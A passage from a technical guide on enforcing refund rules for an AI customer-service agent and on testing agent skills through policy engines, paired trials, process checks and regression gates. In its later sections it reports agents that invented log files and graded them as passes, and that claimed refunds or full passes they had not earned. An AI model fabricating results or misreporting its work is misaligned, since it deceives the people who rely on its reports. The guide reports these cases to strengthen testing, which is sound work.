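These restrictions allow software to analyse the policies mathematically. AWS's analysis finds, for example, a policy that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. Cedar also settles contradictions in a fixed way. If somebody wrote rule (a) as a prohibition and the contradictory rule (e) from the previous section as a permission, the prohibition would always override the permission.

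A policy can be valid and still fail to match the rule it was meant to enforce. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the code below it permits only amounts under $500, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. A check for impossible or contradictory conditions would not catch this, because the policy is consistent. Somebody has to test the boundary, which for the shop means trying refunds of 199.99, 200 and 200.01 euros.

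Researchers have met the same problem on a larger scale. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the guarantees of deterministic enforcement hold only if the policy is correct, and treats reliably translating natural language into policy as an unsolved problem. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, three of the compiled rules did not match the sentences they were supposed to enforce. That system stores each rule with its original sentence, so a reviewer can at least compare them.

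Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a rule language closer to the way people describe procedures. A rule names a trigger, a condition and a response:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
  amount_above_200
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The software evaluates this rule before the agent acts. The name amount_above_200 refers to a small function that somebody has to write, or ask a model to write. The response user_inspection pauses the agent and asks the user whether to proceed. In the web shop the user is the customer, who would approve her own refund, so the shop would have to program a response that asks a manager instead. Another built-in response asks the agent's model to examine its own plan, which leaves the decision with the model.

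Google took the opposite approach with semantic governance, in which an administrator writes a rule in English and a language model applies it to every proposed tool call. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* gives the example rule "Disallow automated processing of refund requests, for amounts in excess of $75" and describes how the engine would block an $89 refund. The model receives the user's request, the chat history, the available tools and the rules, and returns ALLOW or DENY with a reason. By default, it also denies calls that don't match what the user asked for, even if they break no rule.

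The agent can't skip this check, so it is an enforced control. But a second model applies the rule, and it may misread the rule just as the agent's model might. AWS, which sells the competing product, argues that natural language is "too ambiguous for security-critical infrastructure". Google replies, in effect, that some business rules are too complex to hard-code. A model can look back through the conversation for the customer's "yes", which Cedar can't do, but for a limit of 200 euros there is no good reason to risk a misreading.

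Auditing is another reason to use deterministic rules where possible. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an auditor can reproduce a decision only if identical inputs always give the same result. Google's log records the model's stated reason for each verdict, but the same request might get a different verdict later. The model's check also uses tokens each time, 1,859 of them for one logged refund in Google's documentation. Wang and colleagues report delays of milliseconds for AgentSpec.

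The products mix the two approaches. Google recommends its semantic rules in addition to ordinary access controls, which block every connection that nobody has explicitly allowed, according to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*. For AWS, Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a Cedar policy that compares a content filter's scores with a threshold. Even a formally verified rule can depend on a model's interpretation. *VeriGuard* (2025) checks the code of its policies mathematically, but in the experiments a language model extracted the values the code used. If such a model wrongly recorded that the customer had agreed, the verified code would allow the refund. An approver should therefore ask where each input to a rule comes from.

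### What enforcement costs in legitimate work

A rule that blocks every refund would satisfy all four of the shop's constraints, so an approver needs to know how much legitimate work a control blocks as well as which violations it prevents. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of household robots, their rules stopped every hazardous task but also reduced the share of safe tasks the agent completed from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. In their test with risky programming requests, the rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless on inspection. The researchers had written these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so rules for unfamiliar situations might do worse.

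Enforcing rules doesn't have to make agents worse at their tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested enforced rules in simulated airline and retail customer service, where the software typically denied calls because consent was missing or refund details were wrong. In the runs where it denied at least one call, compliance improved and the agents still completed their tasks about as well. An agent that gets an error can correct the call. The agents also kept the written policy in their instructions, which Bakal recommends so that an agent can plan within its limits.

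For this reason, the shop should leave short versions of its enforced rules in SKILL.md, but the 200-euro limit is better kept only in the payment system. If that system returns an error such as "needs a manager's approval", the skill only has to tell the agent what to do next, and nobody has to edit the skill when the limit changes.

An organisation can estimate how often a rule would block legitimate actions before enforcing it. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode, in which the engine logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. The shop could run a new rule this way on two weeks of real refunds and see which legitimate ones it would have stopped, though the rule wouldn't protect anyone during that time.

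Broad rules need this treatment most. Google Cloud's *Govern agent skills* suggests a rule against loading any skill that can send messages when the chat history contains text from an incoming email. The rule is a sensible defence against hidden instructions, but refund-request sends a confirmation email, so the agent couldn't load it for any customer who writes in by email.

### Which control fits each refund rule

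The shop could divide its four rules like this:

| Rule | Enforced control | Left to the model | Legitimate work it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Manager's approval | limit and one-time code in the payment system | asking for approval, passing the case on | justified large refunds while no manager is available |
| (b) Customer's confirmation | a button in the customer's account | explaining the amount | refunds for customers who agree in the chat but never press the button |
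| (c) Card data | no card numbers from lookup_order; emails only to the address on the order | not repeating card details that a customer types | messages to customers who have lost access to that address |
| (d) No promised date | a fixed template for emails | everything it writes in the chat | helpful additions to the email |

Rule (a) belongs in the payment system because the amount is a number and a mistake costs money. A policy engine could apply the same limit, but the payment system can also add up split refunds and look up approval codes.

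The button for rule (b) works because the model can't press it, but the shop might reasonably require it only for refunds above a certain amount. An unconfirmed refund of 12 euros does little harm, and making every customer log in would annoy many of them.

Rule (c) is easiest to keep if the agent never sees the card number. If lookup_order returns only the last four digits, the agent can't leak the rest from the order system. If send_email takes an order number and looks up the address itself, the agent can't choose who receives the email. Customers may still type their card number into the chat. A filter on outgoing emails could look for long numbers that pass the check-digit test used for payment cards. About one in ten random numbers also passes, so the filter would sometimes block an email containing a harmless tracking number.

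Rule (d) is the hardest to enforce because an agent can break it without calling a tool. For emails, software can fill the order number and amount into confirmation-email.txt, leaving the model nothing to write. Chat replies don't pass through a tool gateway, and Google Cloud states that its semantic rules don't intercept ordinary conversation. A word filter on replies would miss promises that name no date and might block a harmless "your order of 3 March". A model judge could check every reply before the customer sees it and would catch more, but it would slow down the conversation and have to interpret the rule. It might also block "banks usually take three to five working days", which is useful and arguably not a promise.

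The shop can at least make rule (d) easier to follow by giving the agent something to say:

```
(d) If the customer asks when the money will arrive, reply: "Your
bank decides when the money appears in your account, so I can't
give you a date." Don't add an estimate of your own.
```

This settles the question about the banks, since the agent may no longer mention three to five days. Some customers will find the answer unhelpful. The shop can find out only by testing whether the agent follows the rule under pressure. It can probably tolerate an occasional lapse, because a broken promise about a date does far less harm than an unapproved refund.

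## Testing whether an agent finds the skill and does better with it

Only the scripts in a skill can have unit tests, which test one part by itself. For example, a developer can check that refund_amount.py returns 245 euros for the kettle bought partly with a voucher. The instructions in SKILL.md can't be tested alone because, as *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) points out, a skill is "inert text until a model reads it". Any test of the instructions also tests the model that interprets them, so it is an integration test, which tests several parts together.

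An agent may also solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so Destefanis recommends judging a skill by its pass rate over several runs. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, doesn't fully remove this variation. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark for skills, ran every task three times even with the temperature set to zero.

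### Building the test set

Destefanis advises writing the tests before the skill. The skill writer runs the agent on typical tasks without any skill, notes where it fails, turns those failures into test cases, and then writes only the instructions needed to pass them. This keeps the writer from explaining things the agent already does correctly.

OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals*, a guide for skill authors, uses four kinds of request. The shop's versions might be:

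| Kind of request | Example | Should the skill load? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Use refund-request for order 4471." | yes |
| Indirect | "My kettle arrived broken and I want my money back." | yes |
| Indirect, with extra detail | "I'm moving on Friday, the kettle for the new kitchen is cracked, and I don't want another one." | yes |
| Negative | "You refunded me last week. Why can't I see the money?" | no |

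The negative example is useful because it sounds like a refund request. An agent that misread it could pay the customer twice. A question about the weather would be a weaker negative example, because almost any skill description would pass it.

Each case also needs an expected outcome. In ACES, the evaluation framework that Kevin and colleagues built at NVIDIA, a case could look like this:

```
{
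  "id": "faulty-kettle",
  "question": "My kettle from order 4471 arrived broken.
               I want my money back.",
  "expected_skill": "refund-request",
  "expected_script": "scripts/refund_amount.py",
  "ground_truth": "The agent offers 245 euros and asks whether
                   to pay it. It has not paid anything.",
  "expected_behavior": [
    "Looked up order 4471 before naming an amount",
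    "Did not call issue_refund"
  ]
}
```

The ground_truth field describes the right result, and expected_behavior lists steps that a model judge checks for in the trace. In a negative case, expected_skill is null.

This case ends with the agent's question because rule (b) requires the customer to reply. To test a complete refund, the shop needs a scripted customer who answers and test copies of its three tools, so that no real money moves. The test payment system is better evidence than the agent's final message, since an agent can write "I've refunded you" without calling issue_refund.

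ACES can also generate test cases from SKILL.md and revise them using recorded runs. This saves work, but if the skill's author typed 300 euros instead of 200 in rule (a), the generated tests may contain the same mistake. And if a recorded run used the skill, ACES can end up grading later runs without the skill against that run's answer. Kevin and colleagues let skill authors write their own requirements in a file called EVAL.md, which overrides whatever the model generated. Someone who knows the refund policy should write that file.

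### Whether the agent opens the skill

A trigger test checks only whether the agent loaded SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* recommends writing about 20 requests, half of which should trigger the skill, and running each three times. A request's trigger rate is the share of its runs in which the skill loaded. By default, a request that should trigger the skill passes if its rate is above 0.5, and a request that should not trigger it passes if its rate is below 0.5.

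That threshold is too low for refund-request. A request passes if it loads the skill in two runs out of three, even though the agent handles the third run without having seen the refund rules. Three runs are also too few to measure the loading rate well. A request that loads the skill 70 per cent of the time would still pass 78 per cent of such tests. For its most common requests, the shop could require the skill to load in 20 runs out of 20, though even that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent.

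Short requests need particular attention. Agent Skills warns that an agent may ignore a perfectly matching skill if it can handle the task with its basic tools. For example, the agent may skip the skill when asked "Refund order 4471, please" because it already has issue_refund. If rewording the skill's description doesn't help, the shop can have the harness load the skill in every refund conversation.

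Authors who keep rewording a description until it passes may end up with one that works only for the test requests. Agent Skills therefore suggests using about 60 per cent of the requests to find problems and the remaining 40 per cent only to compare versions. If "my toaster is dead" fails to trigger the skill, the author should describe faulty goods in general rather than add the word "toaster". Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing and testing other skills, automates this process. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports better triggering for five of the company's six public document skills, but doesn't say by how much.

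### Paired trials and skill lift

Testers can use a paired trial to find out whether the skill improves results. They run the same task with and without the skill and keep everything else the same, including the model, harness, tools and grading. Each run starts in a fresh session so that nothing carries over. Skill lift is the score with the skill minus the score without it. When an author revises a skill, Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills* suggests using the previous version as the baseline.

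Suppose the shop runs 20 refund tasks in pairs. The agent solves 12 without the skill and 16 with it:

| | Solved with the skill | Failed with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the skill | 11 | 1 |
| Failed without the skill | 5 | 3 |

The lift is 16/20 − 12/20 = 0.20. This looks like a clear improvement, but chance could easily produce it. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, considers only the six tasks whose result changed. If the skill made no difference, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one is

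p = 2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.22.

The 6 is the number of ways to get five gains and one loss, the 1 is the number of ways to get six gains, and the factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. A useless skill would produce a result at least this uneven more than one time in five. The trial doesn't show that the skill is useless either, since a rough 95 per cent interval for the lift runs from −0.02 to 0.42.

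If the skill really fixes a quarter of the tasks and breaks one in twenty, as it did in this trial, the shop would need about 60 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of a p-value below 0.05. With 40 tasks, the chance is only a little over half. If the true lift is 0.10 and the skill still changes the result of 30 per cent of tasks, the shop would need more than 230 tasks for the same 80 per cent chance. Running the same 20 tasks three times isn't a substitute for 60 different tasks, because repeated runs measure how consistent the agent is on those 20, not how well it handles requests the shop never tried.

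Removing easy tasks after the trial would distort the result. Agent Skills recommends dropping individual checks that pass both with and without the skill, because they don't help measure its value. If the shop applied this advice to whole tasks, it would drop the 11 that the agent solved both times. The agent solved one of the remaining nine without the skill and five with it, so the lift would rise from 0.20 to 0.44 although neither the skill nor the evidence had changed. The shop would also lose some useful tests. A check that the agent never pays 260 euros without approval should stay in the set even if the agent passes it today with and without the skill.

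### Tools that run the trials

Anthropic's skill-creator runs test cases in parallel, each with a separate agent in a clean context, and records pass rates, time and tokens. To compare outputs produced with and without the skill, a model judges them without being told which is which. The tool requires no coding, and Anthropic says most skill authors are subject experts, not engineers.

The procedure in OpenAI's guide requires some programming. A script runs Codex and saves the trace, then a short program checks whether the agent ran the expected commands and created the expected files. A second Codex run can grade style against a fixed list of criteria. OpenAI considers 10 to 20 prompts enough to catch regressions early. The procedure doesn't include a run without the skill, so it can detect when a skill stops working but can't show that the skill improves the agent's results.

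NVIDIA has released its method as an open-source tool, SkillEvaluator. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication*, the tool's live trials can block a skill from publication. The trials can't run unless the skill's author supplies test tasks.

### Testing beside other skills

In use, an agent might have exchange-item and order-status available as well as refund-request. A customer who writes "I want a new kettle or my money back" could need either refund-request or exchange-item. ACES therefore has two modes. In isolation mode, the target skill is the only one available. Group mode adds a fixed set of other skills to both halves of the paired trial, so the agent has to choose.

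Kevin and colleagues subtract the lift in isolation from the lift in a group and call the difference the routing premium. They treat a value near or below zero as a sign that the skill's name and description may not distinguish it from its neighbours. A negative value does suggest this, but the difference may also be zero when nothing is wrong, for example if the agent opens refund-request every time in both modes. The shop would learn more by comparing the trigger rates directly.

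A crowded catalogue can slow the agent down long before it affects results. Kevin and colleagues tested five skills in two harnesses with between 1 and 50 skills visible. With up to 20 skills, the average lift stayed between 0.133 and 0.149, but the average run time grew from 258 to 451 seconds. With 50 skills, runs averaged 1,290 seconds, and the pass rate with the target skill was 0.55, compared with 0.725 when that skill was the only one visible. Five skills are too few to establish a general limit, but an organisation with dozens of skills should test in a catalogue of realistic size.

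### What the large trials found

Kevin and colleagues compared 947 pairs of runs, with and without a skill, using 58 NVIDIA production skills in four harnesses. The average composite score was 0.533 without the skill and 0.746 with it, a lift of 0.2134. Lift was positive in 72.8 per cent of pairs, zero in 18 per cent and negative in 9 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the average lift is 0.197 to 0.230, or 0.190 to 0.235 after allowing for many pairs sharing a skill. Neither the rule-based nor the model-judged scan scores from their earlier document checks predicted which skills would have high lift.

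The composite is the plain average of six measures:

| Measure | What earns points | Average lift |
|---|---|---|
| Skill execution | reading the skill, running its script, keeping the order, recovering from errors | 0.326 |
| Behaviour check | showing the behaviours the author listed | 0.298 |
| Skill efficiency | opening only relevant skills, wasting few tool calls | 0.276 |
| Goal accuracy | achieving the user's goal | 0.217 |
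| Accuracy | giving an answer that matches the reference | 0.143 |
| Security | avoiding leaks, destructive commands and forbidden files | about 0.02, by subtraction |

The composite score favours agents that have the skill. Suppose one agent has refund-request and another doesn't, and both refund the correct 60 euros after the customer agrees. The second agent still loses points for not reading a file it didn't have. About 70 per cent of the composite lift comes from the first three measures, which largely reward steps like reading that file. Kevin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also report an outcome-only lift of 0.1799, averaged over accuracy and goal accuracy.

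Even accuracy depends partly on skill selection, because one of its five questions is whether the agent identified the correct skill. Goal accuracy, probably the best single measure of the outcome, rose from 0.472 to 0.689, so the skills appear to have improved results as well as adherence to their steps. But model judges scored these measures, and nobody checked the live grades against human ones.

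Missing runs could also make a skill look better than it is. The main analysis leaves out any pair in which one run has no score, so a skill that made the agent crash would not be penalised for it. When Kevin and colleagues counted such cases as failures in the data they could reconstruct, the composite lift fell from 0.215 to 0.184, which is still a substantial gain.

SkillsBench uses a program instead of a model judge to check whether the agent succeeded at each task. Its current version has 87 tasks in eight fields. Li and colleagues ran every task three times with skills and three times without, in 18 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 9,396 runs. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The pass rate rose by 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and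 9.7 in mathematics, perhaps because models already know more about programming and mathematics.

These figures are probably higher than an ordinary organisation would get. Reviewers accepted only tasks that were much easier with skills, and rejected those with no measurable difference with or without them. Selecting tasks this way has the same effect as dropping 11 of the shop's 20 tasks. Li and colleagues also chose unusually good skills, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on their scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. They did not include a control condition with irrelevant text of the same length, so the extra context may explain part of the gain.

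### Why lift changes with the model

When Kevin and colleagues compared models in Codex, GPT-5.5 had a smaller lift from skills than the others because it scored much higher without them. Its scores with skills were still high. If a new model solves 18 of the shop's 20 tasks unaided, even the best possible skill can add only two, a lift of 0.10.

Li and colleagues therefore also report normalised gain, the share of the remaining failures that a skill removes:

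g = (pass rate with − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without).

In the shop's trial, g = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. If the new model solves 18 tasks without the skill and 19 with it, g is still 0.5, although the lift has fallen to 0.05.

Weaker models can gain less from skills than stronger ones. In SkillsBench, the weakest combination of model and harness, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands, solved 16 per cent of tasks without skills and gained only 4.1 percentage points with them. GPT-5.5 in Codex started at 46.8 per cent and gained 19.7 points. The harness also affects the gain. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands. A supplier's figure for the gain from a skill therefore doesn't carry over to an organisation that uses a different model or harness.

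Anthropic distinguishes skills that teach a model something it can't yet do reliably from skills that record how a team wants things done. An organisation may be able to retire the first kind when a better model passes the same tests without the skill. Refund-request mostly belongs to the second kind, because even a very capable model needs to be told that this shop requires approval for refunds above 200 euros. If the test set contains only small, simple refunds, a strong model will score well without the skill, and the shop might wrongly conclude that it no longer needs it.

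### When a skill makes the agent worse

In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, which could be due to chance alone. The traces are more informative than the pass rates. In them, Li and colleagues found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the agent would have used by default, or had it use a program it couldn't debug. These skills presented one correct method, with no guidance on when a simpler one would do.

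In three combinations of model and harness, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills written by agents than with no skill. Agents first wrote skills for each task, and fresh agents then tried to solve the task with them. Some of the fresh agents never found the skills, and some skills contained mistakes stated with confidence. Part of the drop came from the set-up, because writing the skill could displace work on the task. An organisation that lets agents write skills should still test those skills in a paired trial before trusting them.

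A loss can also mean that the test is faulty. Suppose the shop's one lost task involves a broken mug worth 12 euros. With the skill, the agent reads the refund policy and asks for a photo, but the customer has thrown the mug away. Without the skill, the agent refunds the customer. If the policy requires a photo, the agent with the skill was right and the test's expected outcome was wrong. If the shop doesn't need photos for items this cheap, the policy needs an exception.

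### Scoring usefulness and security separately

A skill can make an agent better at handling refunds but more careless with card data. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes SkillTester, a service that scores each skill separately for utility and security. The utility score comes from paired agent runs, although Kevin and colleagues list SkillTester among tools that run no live agent.

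A task earns 100 utility points if the agent succeeds only with the skill, and none if it fails with the skill or never opens it. If the agent succeeds both ways, the task earns between 20 and 100 points depending on time and tokens. Equal cost earns 50, and a skill that doubles both earns 35. Assuming equal cost and that the agent always opened the skill, refund-request would score

(5 × 100 + 11 × 50 + 4 × 0) / 20 = 52.5.

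This number is hard to interpret without the underlying results. A skill that changed nothing would score 50 on tasks the agent could already solve. A task that the skill breaks earns zero, the same as one the agent fails both with and without the skill, so the score can hide harm. If a skill broke 10 of 20 tasks that the agent had solved without it, its lift would be −0.50, but its utility score would still be 25. An approver should ask how many tasks were gained and how many were lost.

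SkillTester tests security by giving the agent risky requests in three groups, covering unsafe actions, access beyond the skill's purpose, and sensitive data. The score is the average of the three pass rates. A score of 100 is labelled "Pass", 80 or more is "Caution", and anything lower is "Risky". All failures within a group count equally, so sending a card number to a stranger could lower the score no more than writing a harmless detail to a log. SkillTester doesn't run these tests without the skill, so a failure doesn't show whether the skill caused it.

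Wang and colleagues describe the method but report no results for any skills, and they call the thresholds a starting point. Keeping the two scores separate is still sensible, because leaking a card number is not offset by handling kettles correctly, however many times the agent does so.

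## Testing how the work was done, and testing again after each change

Suppose the agent pays 245 euros, the correct amount, to the customer with the broken kettle, without looking up her order. It subtracts the voucher from the price, using the figures in her message. A test that checks only the payment system would pass this run. But the next customer may misremember the price or lie about it, and the agent will pay whatever she claims.

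Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a "corrupt success". They looked for such runs in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. A model judge checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered her questions. In the shop, many successes failed at least one of these six checks:

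| Model | Successful runs | Successful runs that passed all six checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral ranks above Kimi if only the result counts, but below it if the process counts too. Depending on the model and setting, 27 to 78 per cent of successes were corrupt, meaning that the result was right but the run failed at least one of six checks on the process. Some of these failures would matter to any shop, such as Mistral's wrong arithmetic in refund calculations. Others might not, because the checks count equally and an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline setting and agreed with the judge on 94 to 95 per cent of them.

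### Four kinds of process check

A process check compares the trace, or the data a run leaves behind, with how the agent should have worked. For refund-request, the four main kinds could look like this:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | The agent ran refund_amount.py and used no tool outside the skill's list. |
| Arguments | The amount in issue_refund equals the amount the script returned. |
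| Order | lookup_order came before issue_refund. |
| Scope and stored data | The agent opened only this customer's order, and the payment system now holds exactly one refund for it. |

A short program can do the order check:

```
def lookup_precedes_refund(calls):
    seen = {}              # order number -> turn of the first lookup
    for c in calls:
        order = c.args.get("order_id")
        if c.tool == "lookup_order" and c.succeeded:
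            seen.setdefault(order, c.turn)
        if c.tool == "issue_refund":
            if order not in seen or seen[order] >= c.turn:
                return False
    return True
```

The program compares order numbers as well as tool names. Otherwise an agent could look up order 4417, refund order 4471 and pass. The program also requires the lookup to come in an earlier turn than the refund, because an agent that sends lookup_order and issue_refund together has decided on the refund before seeing the order. A run without any refund also passes this check, so a test case that should end in a refund needs a second check that the payment system recorded one.

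Checks on how an agent did its work can easily become too strict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect. It says grading the result is often better than grading the path. Its example refund test still requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 dollars and send a confirmation, but doesn't specify an order.

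The shop can follow this advice by adding a process check only where it can name the harm a different process would do. Paying before looking up the order can cost money. Reading the refund policy before or after running the script makes no difference, so the test shouldn't check that order. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which looks for broken procedures in runs with perfect outcome scores, has examples of both kinds. In 128 of 140 Claude traces, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the benchmark's protocol forbids but which needn't affect the result. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of calling the required calculator, which could produce a wrong amount next time.

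### IBM's study of two company skills

In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) applied process checks to two skills from an IBM system. The revenue skill divides a company's revenue among nine applications according to the processor time, memory and traffic each uses. The productivity skill also retrieves cloud costs and compares them with the revenue. Both write their results to a database that other agents read, so a mistake can spread to those agents.

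Each skill had two versions of its instructions. The researchers tested both versions in Claude Code and Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 240 runs. They applied 104 checks to each revenue run and 80 to each productivity run.

| What counted as a correct result | Runs that passed | Of these, runs with another deviation |
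|---|---|---|
| Final numbers only | 175 | 162 (92.6%) |
| Broader final state | 164 | 151 (92.1%) |

The final numbers were each application's revenue and, for the productivity skill, also the total cost and the productivity. The broader definition had seven checks per skill, which also covered other stored values and the answer's structure. In that row, a deviation means a failed check on the trace itself. All 120 revenue runs got the final numbers right, but each also had some other deviation.

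Of the 162 runs, 106 had inconsistent data at some point, 66 skipped a phase or a required tool, 55 used a tool outside the permitted list, and 43 made redundant calls or the wrong number of calls. Some runs had several of these problems.

A separate Python script calculated the expected values by calling the same monitoring systems as the agent. It didn't use the agent's trace, so a mistake in the agent's run couldn't affect the expected values. The shop could calculate expected refunds from its order database in the same way, but if it used refund_amount.py to do so, a bug in that script would affect both the agent and the test. A weakness of IBM's method is that the live data can change between the agent's run and the script's.

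The test cases are templates with placeholders that the software fills in for each run. The shop's version might look like this:

```
{"id": "refund_amount_correct",
 "tool": "issue_refund",
 "order_id": "$order_id",
 "amount": "$expected_refund",
 "depends_on": "looked_up_correct_order"}
```

The same template works for a kettle and a toaster. Fixed values would have caused many false alarms in the IBM study. Vo and colleagues calculated that fixing the expected values for the productivity skill at the most common ones would have put at least one value out of tolerance in 80 of the 120 runs.

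The depends_on line lets the software trace failures to their roots. If the agent looks up the wrong order, the amount and the confirmation email will probably be wrong too. A developer who sees all three failures can start with the lookup. In the IBM study, tracing failures this way reduced an average of 6.34 failed checks per run to 2.65 root failures. The researchers drew the dependency links by hand, and nobody independently verified that the supposed roots caused the other failures.

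### How much the 92 per cent means

A deviation in this study is a difference from what the test writers expected, and it may be harmless. The most disputed case concerned memory use on one server, which couldn't be sensibly divided among the applications. The check required a zero, but the monitoring tool could return the figure for the whole server. The skill's instructions didn't specify which was correct, so the check exposed a gap in them but didn't prove the agent wrong. In 71 runs, using an "irrelevant" tool was a root failure, but some of these tools were ordinary harness utilities. Even without that check, all 162 runs had at least one other deviation.

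The share of runs that fail at least one check also depends on the number of checks. A run with a 1 per cent chance of failing each of 100 independent checks will fail at least one 63 per cent of the time. If a company reports deviations in 92 per cent of runs, it may have careless agents or a strict test suite, and an approver can't tell which from that figure alone. The approver learns more from how often each check failed and what harm the failure could do.

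Technical faults don't explain the result, because 136 of the 147 correct runs without an unrecovered error still had a deviation. The study shows that runs can produce correct numbers despite many departures from the expected process. But both skills come from one system, share part of their work and used one portfolio of applications, with one date range each, so another company can't use the study to predict how many departures to expect.

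Software decided most of the checks. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was used where exact matching would have been too strict, for example when two differently worded database queries meant the same thing. Two of the researchers reviewed 60 of its verdicts and agreed with 57. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 86 to 98 per cent. The reviewers weren't independent, and the judge also graded runs by the same model, Sonnet 4.6.

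### Testing every proposed change

*AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at NVIDIA that tests a skill whenever a developer proposes a change to it. Each skill can have a file called eval.config with test requests, expected outcomes and the credentials the test needs. The system finds the skills affected by the change, installs each one in a clean session and has an agent carry out the test requests. A second agent grades the run. Suggested corrections then appear beside the relevant lines of the proposed change, and the developer can accept them with a click.

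The second agent is there because of an earlier failure. An agent found a configuration entry missing from a skill, added it, ran the skill again and gave it a 100 per cent pass. It also wrote the test criteria after seeing the corrected output. The grade was accurate for the repaired skill, but users would have received the version with the entry still missing.

AEVAL now writes the criteria before the run, and the grader receives only the request, the trace, the output files and these criteria. A criterion fails if the agent had to repair something to meet it. In one test, a skill for image segmentation told the agent to use an action called segment_train, but the action's name in the software was train. The agent corrected the name and finished the task. AEVAL recorded the correction, failed the criterion that the action names work as written, and suggested the right name to the developer.

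In the most worrying finding, agents could not reach the cluster of graphics processors that a skill needed, so they invented a complete set of log files and graded them as passes. Anand and colleagues added an instruction forbidding simulated results, and the agent then recorded the connection failure. With such failures recorded, the system can repeat a test after a technical failure and block the change only when the skill is at fault. However, the ban is itself a natural-language constraint, which a model could break. The shop can avoid relying on the ban by reading refunds from the test payment system, as it does in its outcome tests.

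AEVAL's criteria are a weak point for regression testing, which checks whether something that used to work has stopped working. AEVAL writes a new list for each run from SKILL.md and the expected outcome. In six comparable runs, the lists had between 10 and 18 criteria, so their pass rates can't be compared directly. Like the tests that ACES generates, the lists can also repeat a mistake in SKILL.md. If somebody deletes rule (b), the new list may no longer include a check that the customer confirmed. The shop should keep its criteria in a fixed file, and someone other than the skill's author should approve changes to it.

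The same six runs show how much the choice of model affects the gate. Agents from two model families found the same underlying problems, but those from one family marked an average of 41 per cent of their suggestions as serious enough to block the change, while those from the other marked 82 per cent. Apart from these runs, the evidence for AEVAL consists of individual cases.

### What should trigger a rerun

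Skills change often in substance. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced the revisions of 3,159 skills and found that most changed a rule or a procedure. A test result applies to one combination of skill, model, harness and tools, and a change to any of them can make it out of date:

| What changed | What could go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's description | The agent opens the wrong skill or none | Trigger tests, with neighbouring skills installed |
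| Steps, rules or scripts | The agent skips a step or misapplies a rule | Unit tests for scripts, then all outcome, process and constraint tests for this skill |
| The model | Any behaviour | Everything, including runs without the skill to measure skill lift again |
| The harness | Loading, permissions, tool calls, lost instructions | Everything, plus a test of each hook and permission |
| A tool's interface | Wrong arguments or scope | Argument, scope and stored-data checks for every skill that uses the tool |

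A change of harness may look like a technical detail, but in the IBM study it changed which version of the instructions worked well. The second version of the revenue skill had 904 words instead of 1,379 and omitted many exact requirements. This is how many percentage points more of the checks the agents passed with the longer version:

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.2 | 12.9 |
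| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.3 | −0.4 |

A team that shortened its instructions for GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code would have seen no loss, but could then have lost almost 13 points by moving to Codex. Technical errors may explain part of the difference, since 38 Codex runs across the study had unrecovered errors, compared with 5 in Claude Code. The difference is still a reason to test again after a move.

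Tool changes can also make the tests wrong. Suppose the payment provider changes the unit of issue_refund from euros to cents. The agent still sends 245, and the argument check still passes because it compares the amount with 245, but the customer receives 2.45 euros. Only a check of the stored payment would catch this. The IBM researchers designed their templates to keep working when data changes, but they didn't test them after a real change to a tool.

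If several things need changing, the shop should change them one at a time. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, considers changing the model and the prompt at the same time the riskiest case, because nobody can tell which change caused a failure. The shop can first test the old skill with the new model, then the new skill with the new model.

### When a hosted model changes without notice

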